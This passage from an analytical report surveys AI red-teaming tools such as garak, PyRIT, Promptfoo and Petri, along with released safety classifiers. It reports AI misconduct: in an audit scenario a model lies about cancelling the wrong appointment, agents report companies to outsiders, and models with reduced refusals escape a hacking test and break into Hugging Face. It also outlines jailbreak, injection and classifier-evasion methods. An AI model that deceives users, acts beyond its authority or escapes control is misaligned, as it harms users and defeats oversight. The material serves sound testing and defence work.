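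Parts of the web have the same difficulty. When engineers proposed the JPEG XL image format for Interop 2026, the existing tests were limited and the engineers were still debating when a browser should show a partly loaded picture. The Interop group put the format on a separate list for investigation and left it out of the main score. AI evaluators seldom set unsettled cases aside in this way. A grader scores a partly harmful answer whether or not people agree on the right score, and averaging the scores hides any disagreement.

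Evaluators could test their own software much as browser makers do. They could publish a few thousand saved answers, each with the grade a correct scorer should give, and run every harness on them. Many cases would be uncontroversial, such as a flat refusal or a right answer in bold type. Such a collection would have caught the bug in Inspect's multiple-choice code.

Several people could independently grade each partial answer, and the collection could include only those on which nearly all the graders agreed. The rest would go on a separate list, like the one for JPEG XL, until somebody wrote a clearer rule. In the earlier example of 200 harmful requests, a conformance test could immediately cover every answer except the 30 partial ones.

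## Red-teaming and auditing tools

Agreed answers are even rarer in red-teaming, where testers look for failures that nobody has listed yet. Few people are good at attacking language models. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which such people said they learned mainly from communities on Twitter and Discord. Several groups have since put part of that knowledge into free software.

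### How a scanner packages expertise

garak, which Nvidia develops, is a scanner. Its designers modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends packets to the computers on a network and analyses what comes back. garak sends prompts to a language model instead.

A *probe* is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. Some probes disguise a forbidden request in an unusual encoding, some use well-known role-play jailbreaks, and one checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could create a harmful package under the same name. A probe may send thousands of prompts. *Buffs* vary them, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. The *generator* connects garak to the target, which can be a model on the user's own machine, a company's hosted model or any other program that returns text. A *detector* then checks each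 answer for failures. The report lists the probes with the most failures first, and a separate log keeps every exchange that garak counted as a failure.

Derczynski and colleagues explain that researchers' attack code often needs significant changes before it runs on other models. Once one contributor has made those changes in garak, other users don't have to repeat them. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, is written for a developer whose security team asks whether a new chatbot can be jailbroken, and who doesn't know the term. That developer can run a first scan the same day.

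The detectors are garak's weakest part. Some search for set phrases, so they miss a model that complies in other words. The detector for invented packages is more reliable because it can look the name up in a public index. Others are small models trained to recognise, for example, toxic language. Derczynski and colleagues call measurements of their accuracy fragile, because each new model writes differently and may need its own set of hand-labelled answers. The graders of refusal tests discussed earlier disagreed mostly about partial answers, and garak's detectors have no obvious advantage on those.

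Even a fairly good detector can mislead when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, and the detector catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. It will flag 18 real failures and 49 harmless answers. The reported failure rate will be 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Somebody has to read the flagged answers, because only about a quarter of them will be real failures.

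### A scanner, a scripting framework and a routine check

PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for building custom attacks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six parts, which a user combines in a short script. Four roughly match parts of garak: targets, collections of prompts, "converters" that alter the prompts, and scorers. The fifth is a memory that stores every exchange, including the original wording of each altered prompt. The sixth is a set of "orchestrators" that run the whole attack, which can last for many turns. In a typical attack, a second AI model writes a message to the target, a scorer judges the reply, and the attacking model tries again using the conversation so far. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password, and report success on the first four of its ten levels.

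Microsoft's PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts, and the company's red team had used it in more than 100 operations by 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), it moved the team from fully manual attacks to attacks supported by automation. So the tool changed how experts worked at Microsoft, though this doesn't show that it did so elsewhere.

Promptfoo, which OpenAI has bought, suits the way software teams already check their work. A developer writes a settings file describing the application and what it must not do, and Promptfoo generates attacks based on it. The team can run these attacks automatically whenever someone edits a prompt or switches models, and block the change if too many succeed.

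| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | The model to scan | A goal and a script | A description of the application and its rules |
| When people typically run it | As an occasional scan | During an expert's investigation | At each software change |
| Main users | Security teams | Professional red teams | Application developers |

Of these three designs, Promptfoo's makes regular testing easiest because nobody has to remember to run the tests, but a team may stop looking at them once they pass every day.

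### One audit in Petri, from instruction to score

Some worrying behaviour appears only over a long conversation, without any jailbreak. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three AI models to look for this behaviour. An *auditor* stages a situation for the *target*, the model under test, and a *judge* scores what happened. The user mainly supplies a *seed*, a short instruction in ordinary language.

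A seed might read, "The target manages bookings for a dental clinic. Let it make a mistake that affects a patient, then have the manager ask about it. See whether it admits the mistake." The auditor names the clinic, writes the target's standing instructions and defines tools for viewing and cancelling bookings. The clinic and its calendar don't exist, so the auditor makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool.

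The auditor plays a receptionist and asks the target to cancel Mr Lee's Tuesday appointment. The calendar shows two patients called Lee, and the target cancels the wrong patient's appointment without checking. The auditor then plays the manager and asks why a patient arrived to find no booking. The target falsely replies that the patient had cancelled by phone. If it had admitted the mistake, the auditor could have rolled the conversation back to an earlier point and tried a different question.

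The judge then reads the transcript. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge can score 38 aspects of behaviour from 1 to 10 and must cite particular messages to justify each score. It might give this target an 8 for deceiving the user and a 1 for flattery. A person can then check the log to see whether the target invented the phone call. If the auditor had mentioned one earlier, the 8 would be a false alarm.

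A full run uses more than 170 built-in seeds, with up to 30 turns each, and takes a few hours. Doing a test like this by hand would mean building the fake clinic, running the models and reading every transcript.

Petri blurs the contrast between documents and code, because the expert's knowledge is in the seeds, which are prose, and the software has a model carry them out. Like other documents, seeds can be too vague. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that when a seed lacked background, the auditor often filled the gaps with unrealistic details, and the researchers had to rewrite the seed. But they could see the problem in a transcript within hours, whereas misreadings of a conventional standard may go unnoticed for years.

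### Petri's results and users

In the first tests of its tool, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's own newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest score, slightly below GPT-5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the highest. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's habit of speculating about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

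The second round, in January 2026, was more convincing on this point. It used 181 seeds, auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, giving each target 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, and both did better than earlier models on most measures.

The averages are hard to interpret in absolute terms, as Anthropic warns, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave in a particular way. In the first round, every model scored below about 0.03 for encouraging users' delusions. Suppose only five of the 111 seeds involved a deluded user. A model that scored 0.6 on each of those five and zero on the rest would average only 0.027 (5 × 0.6 / 111), even though it misbehaved every time it had the chance.

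Individual transcripts can be more useful. In some audits, the target worked as an agent in a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one detail at a time and found that the models did this less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the ocean, which few people would have thought to include in a fixed list of test questions.

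Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says that UK AISI made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. UK AISI had used a version of Petri before the public release, so the method passed very quickly from a developer to a government evaluator. As with Inspect, however, the adopter was already among the most experienced testers in the world. UK AISI's red team now works on Petri with Meridian Labs, which has taken over development from Anthropic.

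Good tools don't guarantee good audits either. Anthropic's *AuditBench* consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it, so the right answer to each audit is known in advance. *AuditBench* found that AI agents doing the auditing may underuse their tools, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

### SATAN, Metasploit and OSS-Fuzz

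Computer security specialists argued about public attack tools long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. In 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced that they would give away SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which searched a network for known weaknesses. According to its documentation, *What SATAN Is*, the tool offered a tutorial on each problem it found, explaining the danger and how to remove it.

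All the weaknesses SATAN checked for were already public. But The Independent reported at the time that the information was hard to find and collate, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. SATAN is an unusually clear example of code spreading knowledge that was already documented.

That was also the complaint against SATAN. The head of the US Defense Department's computer security team compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. Farmer maintained that the program would force administrators to fix flaws they had left open. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations respond to attacks, examined a test version and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two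 days before the release on 5 April. It soon published another, *REVISED SATAN Vulnerability*, because version 1.0 could leak the key that controlled access to SATAN.

Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, contains working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), so a tester can prove that a weakness is real. The security company Rapid7 now owns it and still updates it. Derczynski and colleagues cite it as a model for garak because contributors to either tool can add a new attack as soon as someone discovers it.

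Fuzzing became routine with much less controversy. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Free fuzzers made this easier in the 2010s, but each project still had to set one up and keep it running. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs fuzzers continuously on Google's computers for important open-source projects. The maintainers write a short piece of code that passes inputs to their program. By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025.

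Nobody knows how many of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found would have been found by the maintainers anyway, though volunteers could hardly have paid for that much computing. OSS-Fuzz has two advantages over AI red-teaming tools. Crashes are unambiguous, so there is little need to argue about whether the detector is right. Google also reports each bug privately to the maintainers and normally gives them up to 90 days to fix it before making it public.

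### What public attack code does to attackers and defenders

That delay seems to matter. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) analysed almost 60,000 software flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using records from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before a patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Defenders also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53, and the signatures that security products use to detect attacks arrived later.

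| Flaws published 2017–2020 | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers used |
|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 6.5% | 20% |
| Without public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

The last column follows from Kenna's finding that, of all the flaws, attackers used 3.7% and 1.3% had both attacks and public code. A flaw with public code was therefore about eight times as likely to be attacked. Among the flaws attackers used, those with public code accounted for nearly 15 times as much activity.

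Some of this is surely selection, because researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws worth attacking. Kenna says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only a few, and flaws whose exploits appear before a patch may differ in other ways. Kenna also sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes the link between public code and attacks as loose, since many published exploits are never used and many attackers use unpublished code.

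Publishing a description of a flaw can help attackers even without code. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times. So anyone who objects to public attack tools because they help attackers should have similar worries about detailed written warnings.

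These studies concern ordinary software, which developers repair differently from AI models. A company that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, which shortens the dangerous period. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so a jailbreak that works on it will keep working on every old copy. The evidence favours telling the developer of a hosted model first and adding the attack to a public tool after the fix, but waiting gains much less when the model is open.

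### The dual-use dispute, and two events in July 2026

The case against releasing red-teaming tools is that attackers can use them too, and an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to deal with every failure. Derczynski and colleagues concede that garak may at first help malicious users, but argue that finding and reporting weaknesses makes systems safer overall and that published exploits have encouraged research on defences. They base this argument on experience in cybersecurity, not on measurements of AI tools.

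*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) also argues that secrecy hurts defenders. It found that 36% of a sample of papers on attacking language models came without usable code. Defenders have to rebuild those attacks before they can test for them, and attackers may benefit from the delay. But attackers without the code have to rebuild them too, so the argument holds only if they are quicker or more motivated than defenders. That is plausible for criminals with money at stake, but much less so for casual attackers.

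OpenAI has kept its strongest red-teaming tool, GPT-Red, private. *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a model trained to attack other models with prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in the web pages, emails and files that an AI agent reads. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them, so each side had to improve. In a replica of an earlier contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also took control of a real vending machine run by an AI agent, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

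OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skills don't reach malicious users, and uses its attacks to train the models it sells. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, though a model should learn to resist the attacker it trained against. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which is better evidence of its robustness.

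The security argument for keeping a tool closed is much stronger with GPT-Red than with garak. Most of garak's probes use attacks that are already public, while GPT-Red generates new attacks for each target. But GPT-Red's benefits go to OpenAI's customers. A rival with enough computing power could copy the published method, though a small company that builds on an open model could not. OpenAI could take a middle course, modeled on OSS-Fuzz, by running GPT-Red on other developers' systems and sending them the results privately.

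The day after OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) showed how restrictions can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the company's internal systems. Staff tried to analyse the attack by submitting the intruder's actual commands to leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. They switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

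The incident quickly became political. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is hosting open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

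Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose usual refusals had been reduced and which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. The case is therefore not evidence that criminals already have unrestricted tools and that restrictions hurt only defenders. It shows that a filter that can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder slows the investigator down. Red-teamers face the same problem. Cohere, a hosting company, rejected so many of garak's toxic prompts that Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results, and Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that model providers may block their accounts.

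OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Doing so before the attack would have solved this particular problem. The programme works less well for small organisations that nobody has vetted and that don't yet know they will need it.

### When a scan takes the place of thinking

A written guide can cover the work before and after an attack. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the ways in, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and remediation. garak automates much of the exploitation phase and some of the reporting, but the user still has to do the rest.

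A bank's chatbot might be able to look up balances and read customers' emails. A red-team planner would first ask what the chatbot must never do, such as reveal one customer's balance to another, then map how an attacker could get in and notice that any email could contain hidden instructions. If the bank only runs garak on the underlying model, it will get a long report on toxic language and encoded prompts, with nothing about the accounts. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak doesn't cover weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls. They also argue that nothing counts as a failure without a policy on what a model may do, and that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless".

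A hurried manager is likely to do that, because the report looks like a set of grades. The layout also affects the impression it gives, because garak can group results under several published lists of risks, including OWASP's, and the failures appear in different places depending on the list.

However, many of garak's users would otherwise have tested nothing. Suppose a full red-team exercise finds ten serious problems in a typical system and a scan finds three of them. If a free scanner leads 30 companies that did no testing to run a scan, they find 90 problems in total. If ten other companies run a scan instead of a full exercise, they miss 70 problems they would have found. The scanner is still a net benefit in this case, but it would be a net loss if 13 companies made that switch. Nobody has good figures for the size of either group.

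The manual avoids this temptation, but its eight phases take time and skill, and it is too new for anyone to know how many people will carry them out. The two would work better together if the software made users do some of the planning. Promptfoo already does some of this by having users describe their application. garak could go further and stop with an error unless the user had written down what the system must not do, much as Inspect can stop when nobody has named a grader.

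## Released safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that labels each message in live traffic as allowed or disallowed under some policy, so that the application can block the disallowed ones. Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI publish the weights of such models, so a developer can add a filter without collecting any training examples.

### From message to decision

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot. An *input classifier* receives each customer's message, sometimes with the earlier conversation, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category of harm. If the message passes, the chatbot's model writes an answer, and an *output classifier* checks it before the customer sees it. François and colleagues note that many popular chatbots show a standard refusal when a filter blocks something.

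Some classifiers return a score, and whoever runs the application chooses the threshold for blocking. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which tests defences for systems of AI agents, used a threshold of 0.9 for Meta's PromptGuard, which screens for jailbreaks, and 0.5 for a classifier called TS-Guard. With Meta's tools, its setup also let a message through if a scanner failed. The classifier's weights don't determine how an application handles such a failure, and a bank might prefer to block the message.

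### A built-in list or a written policy

Released classifiers differ most in where their definition of harm comes from.

| Classifier | Maker | Size (billions of parameters) | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 1 to 12 | A fixed list (14 categories in version 3), including privacy and intellectual property |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 to 27 | Sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment |
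| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 to 8 | Nine categories, including "politically sensitive topics" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 | Whatever policy the user supplies |

The maker of a classifier like the first three writes a policy, labels examples according to it and trains a model to reproduce the labels. Sources disagree about whether users can change the policy's list of categories afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) records that none of the three supports user-defined categories, while François and colleagues count Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as customisable. Users can put a different list in Llama Guard's instructions, but the model was still trained on examples labelled according to Meta's list.

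Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. Strict mode treats this text as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba found controversial examples by training stricter and looser versions of a model and marking the cases where the two disagreed. These may not be the cases that people disagree about.

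The choice of mode greatly affects the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful text caught. A perfect score is 100. On the Aegis test prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Alibaba reports an average of 90.0 for English prompts, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each test, which a user can't know in advance. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of another classifier, PolyGuard.

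OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of text, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's staff would write a policy defining cheating. If the model then flagged harmless strategy tips, they could reword the policy and see within minutes how the model applies the new wording, without retraining it.

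gpt-oss-safeguard can misread the policy it is given. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once, and a result counted as correct only if the model matched the reference label for every one. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. A model with a low score on this test can still be fairly accurate on each policy. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

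OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on all content. The model's stated reasoning can also misrepresent the policy, so moderators can't rely on it to explain why the model flagged a post.

### One classifier, four practices

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. This classifier raises false alarms far less often than the garak detector in the earlier example, but most of its flags are still wrong because harmful prompts are so rare.

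Four companies could download this classifier and use it in four different ways.

| What the company does | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Raises the threshold | 600 | 999 |
| Has a slower, better model check each flag | 855 | about 500 |
| Records the flags in a log | 0 | 0 |

The second row is based on the assumption that the higher threshold catches 60% of harmful prompts and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The third is based on the assumption that the slower model confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones. The fourth company has installed the same software as the others, but it has no safety practice unless somebody reads the log.

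People could check the flags instead of having a second model do it. At 30 seconds each, 10,890 flags would take about 91 hours. A company that can't afford this might let blocked users appeal, but many will give up instead, and appeals won't catch the 100 harmful prompts that the classifier missed.

OpenAI uses something like the third method. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant messages, and Safety Reasoner then examines them. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. A small developer can download gpt-oss-safeguard for free but would have to supply the computing power to run it.

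Human review is more practical when there is less to check. *OneShield* (2025) describes how IBM's classifiers screen the training examples that volunteers submit to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. If a classifier flags a submission, the software comments on it and holds it until someone on the project has reviewed it. A false alarm therefore delays the volunteer's submission, whereas in a chatbot it might leave the user without an answer.

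### Performance under other people's rules

Developers usually test a classifier against definitions of harm similar to its own. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found that image classifiers and their benchmarks typically use one fixed policy, so the benchmarks don't measure how well a classifier handles a different one.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% harmful under Bluesky's rules. They also collected 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The table gives results for two safety classifiers, two general-purpose models and Bluesky's own moderation system.

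| System and policy | Share of flags that were right | Share of harmful posts caught | Harmless posts from organisations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's categories | 9% | 42% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 30% | 83% | 2% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 7% | 96% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky's policy | 55% | 67% | 0% |
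| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0% |

The first two columns of numbers come from the random sample of posts, and the third from the organisations. With Meta's categories, about one in eleven of Llama Guard's flags was right, close to the figure in the invented example, even though harmful posts were 27 times as common. Llama Guard did better when given Bluesky's policy, but still worse than Llama 4 Scout, the ordinary model Meta had made it from. The safety training seems to have made the model harder to adapt.

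Shieldstral's developers trained it to follow whatever policy a user supplies, yet it flagged about a third of the random posts. So a classifier can accept a written policy and still apply it poorly. The comparison leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads only text, while many of the posts had pictures.

These numbers are rough because the random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts. The test also puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage, since Meta designed it for conversations with chatbots. But a developer who needs a forum filter may well use it, because the weights are free and the name sounds general.

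Bluesky's system made a very different trade-off, catching few of the harmful posts in the sample but raising no false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues rightly treat the low catch rate as a gap in coverage, though a platform worried about removing innocent posts might deliberately accept some of that gap.

The study also shows how much the wording of a policy matters. Bluesky's descriptions of its labels total 242 words. When the researchers added the reasons behind the rules and detailed instructions for applying them, about 3,000 words in all, the general-purpose models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions it gives its human moderators, so the researchers had to use rules from Hive, the company that supplies Bluesky's automated labelling. Anyone else who tried to copy Bluesky's practice would also lack those instructions.

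Even when given the full policy, two models sometimes labeled the same post differently. Two of the researchers then judged which label was better, and agreed only slightly more often than chance. A better classifier can't settle such cases, because the policy allows both readings.

### Agreement, languages and false alarms

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers of about the same size on some 308,000 sentences from the web. It measured agreement with kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a classifier from academic research, but only 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard and 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge.

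Their lists of harms explain part of this. Among sentences that older word lists and toxicity filters had passed, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxic language and unfair portrayals of groups. A developer who switched from one to the other would enforce different rules, perhaps without meaning to.

All three classifiers also flagged sentences mentioning some groups more often than sentences mentioning others. Among sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 44%. The sentences may have differed in other ways, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But if a support group installed one of these filters, the filter could block the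 people the group exists to help.

Two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91% of the text that the classifiers flagged. This figure overstates the error rate because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The researchers also asked the students whether to remove each sentence from training data, where someone might reasonably keep a sentence that they wouldn't want a chatbot to write.

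Performance varies with language too. *CultureGuard* (2025) tested classifiers in several languages. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 67.5 on prompts and 57.8 on answers, compared with 84.9 and 80.4 for PolyGuard. Llama Guard 4 also scored lower than Llama Guard 3, as it did in Alibaba's English tests. Both groups of testers were promoting their own classifiers, but they had no obvious reason to favor Meta's older version over its newer one. Developers who automatically move to the latest release could get a worse filter.

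*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, calls English scores a "deceptive ceiling". The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 97.3 on the benchmark's English test, but that is weak evidence of how well it would classify text in Yoruba. OpenAI's own multilingual results don't show this either, because they measure how well the model answers exam questions. Its best scores on those questions were 81.9 in Spanish and 52.6 in Yoruba.

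Singapore's government responded to this problem by building its own classifier. *LionGuard 2* (2025) gives an example of the classifier flagging a harmful request, written in local slang and acronyms, that OpenAI's moderation service missed. The developers chose this single example, but few outsiders would have known which slang to include.

False alarms have disrupted research on moderation. The CultureGuard paper left GPT-4o out of its comparison because the provider's filters blocked the test prompts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) asked hosted models to judge Bluesky posts, but providers' filters stopped some of the posts from reaching the models. The paper counted those posts as harmful, which attributes the filters' decisions to the models.

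People trying to get past a classifier can often reword or disguise a request, so its catch rate will usually be lower against them than on ordinary messages.

### How many applications run one

Nobody seems to have counted how many developers use the safety classifiers that companies have released as weights. François and colleagues call live filtering widespread in chat applications but give no figure. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) names filtering services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as examples of the most common commercial type. Given these services, many applications probably filter something, but that isn't evidence that they use released classifiers, because a cloud provider can run its own.

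Some developers have used released classifiers in their own software. The public version of the AILuminate benchmark uses Llama Guard for grading, and Nvidia built its Aegis Guard on Llama Guard. OpenAI says that Discord and other companies helped to test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. These cases show that developers find the models useful as components. Of the companies named here, however, only Discord runs a large service for the public, and helping to test a model doesn't mean that Discord relies on it.

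Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models it hosts, but these don't show whether or how people use a model. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, had to obtain Llama Guard to conclude that it didn't suit Bluesky. Other developers use classifiers to clean training data or search old logs, and never deploy them in a user-facing product. The counts also exclude people who use a classifier through a hosted service. As with testing tools, they don't show whether anyone acts on the results.

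Researchers know more about automated moderation on social networks than in chatbots, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose how they use it. Chatbot companies could similarly disclose which classifier they run, at what threshold, and how often users' appeals succeed.

### Shared tools and separate rules

A released classifier can spread its maker's definition of harm to people who never chose it. Meta based the categories in recent versions of Llama Guard on a list of hazards from MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, with small additions. A hospital that installs the model gets a filter that checks for intellectual property violations, whether or not the hospital cares about them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", defined fairly narrowly as deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history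 or public figures. But that category accounted for 23% of Qwen3Guard's flags on the web sentences that older filters had passed, and a classifier can't reliably tell from a single sentence whether its author was lying.

A released classifier can influence a later one even when the later one uses different categories. Nvidia gave Aegis Guard its own list of categories, but *ThinkGuard* (2025) found from examples of Aegis Guard's output that it still behaved much like Llama Guard.

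For some harms, a shared definition is an advantage. Very few companies want their own definition of child sexual abuse, and a small company is unlikely to improve on a specialist's. Shared definitions are much more worrying for political speech, sex education or insults, where platforms have good reasons to differ.

The nonprofit ROOST tries to share safety tools but not the rules. It grew out of research at Columbia University that Mozilla helped fund, and launched in Paris in February 2025. Surman and Bdeir argue in *ROOST* that many startups, nonprofits and governments lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. Khan reports that ROOST had $27 million from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, but Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among them.

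Bertucio's *Open by Design* explains that ROOST's software detects, labels and routes content, while each platform keeps its own signals and decision rules. A forum for cancer patients and a children's game could use the same program to send doubtful posts to a moderator, even though they define "doubtful" differently. Keeping the rules separate also helps with security, because reading the public code doesn't reveal what a particular platform looks for.

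gpt-oss-safeguard fits this approach well, and ROOST helped OpenAI to test it and write its documentation. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised its "bring your own policies and definitions of harm" design. That removes only part of the maker's influence. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, on which it based the released models, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. If a forum's policy bans "harassment" without defining it, the model will probably fall back on something close to OpenAI's understanding of the word.

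A shared tool that requires users to write their own policy is least useful to organisations that have never written one. Khan warns that small organisations may lack the expertise to adapt ROOST's tools. François and colleagues list the lack of clear guidance among the main obstacles to using filters and propose a practical "cookbook" for developers.

In practice, people who use gpt-oss-safeguard are likely to give it a list of harms they already know. *AprielGuard* (2025) found that the model has no default policy and supplied its own. *CourtGuard* (2026) used the hazard policies of MLCommons, the same source that Meta used. A small platform in a hurry could easily do the same, and a published definition of harm would then spread as text instead of weights. But the platform's staff could read that text and delete a line they disagreed with, which they can't do with a definition that Meta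 has trained into a model.

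## How flaws in reference code spread, and why fixes lag

Someone who finds a mistake in ordinary source code can usually correct it, unlike a user who finds one in Meta's classifier. But correcting the original doesn't fix the copies people already have. Whether and when those copies are corrected depends largely on how people obtained the code.

### Package, copy and imitation

The simplest way to reuse code is to depend on a package. The developer names it in a settings file, and an installer downloads it from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Other developers copy the source code into their own project or fork it. Still others write their own code but make the same design choices as the original.

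```
Package:    authors fix the flaw -> authors publish a release
            -> users update
Copy:       authors fix the flaw -> copier finds out
            -> copier repairs the copy -> copier's users update
Imitation:  authors fix the flaw -> someone spots the same design elsewhere
            -> each project redesigns its own code -> its users update
```

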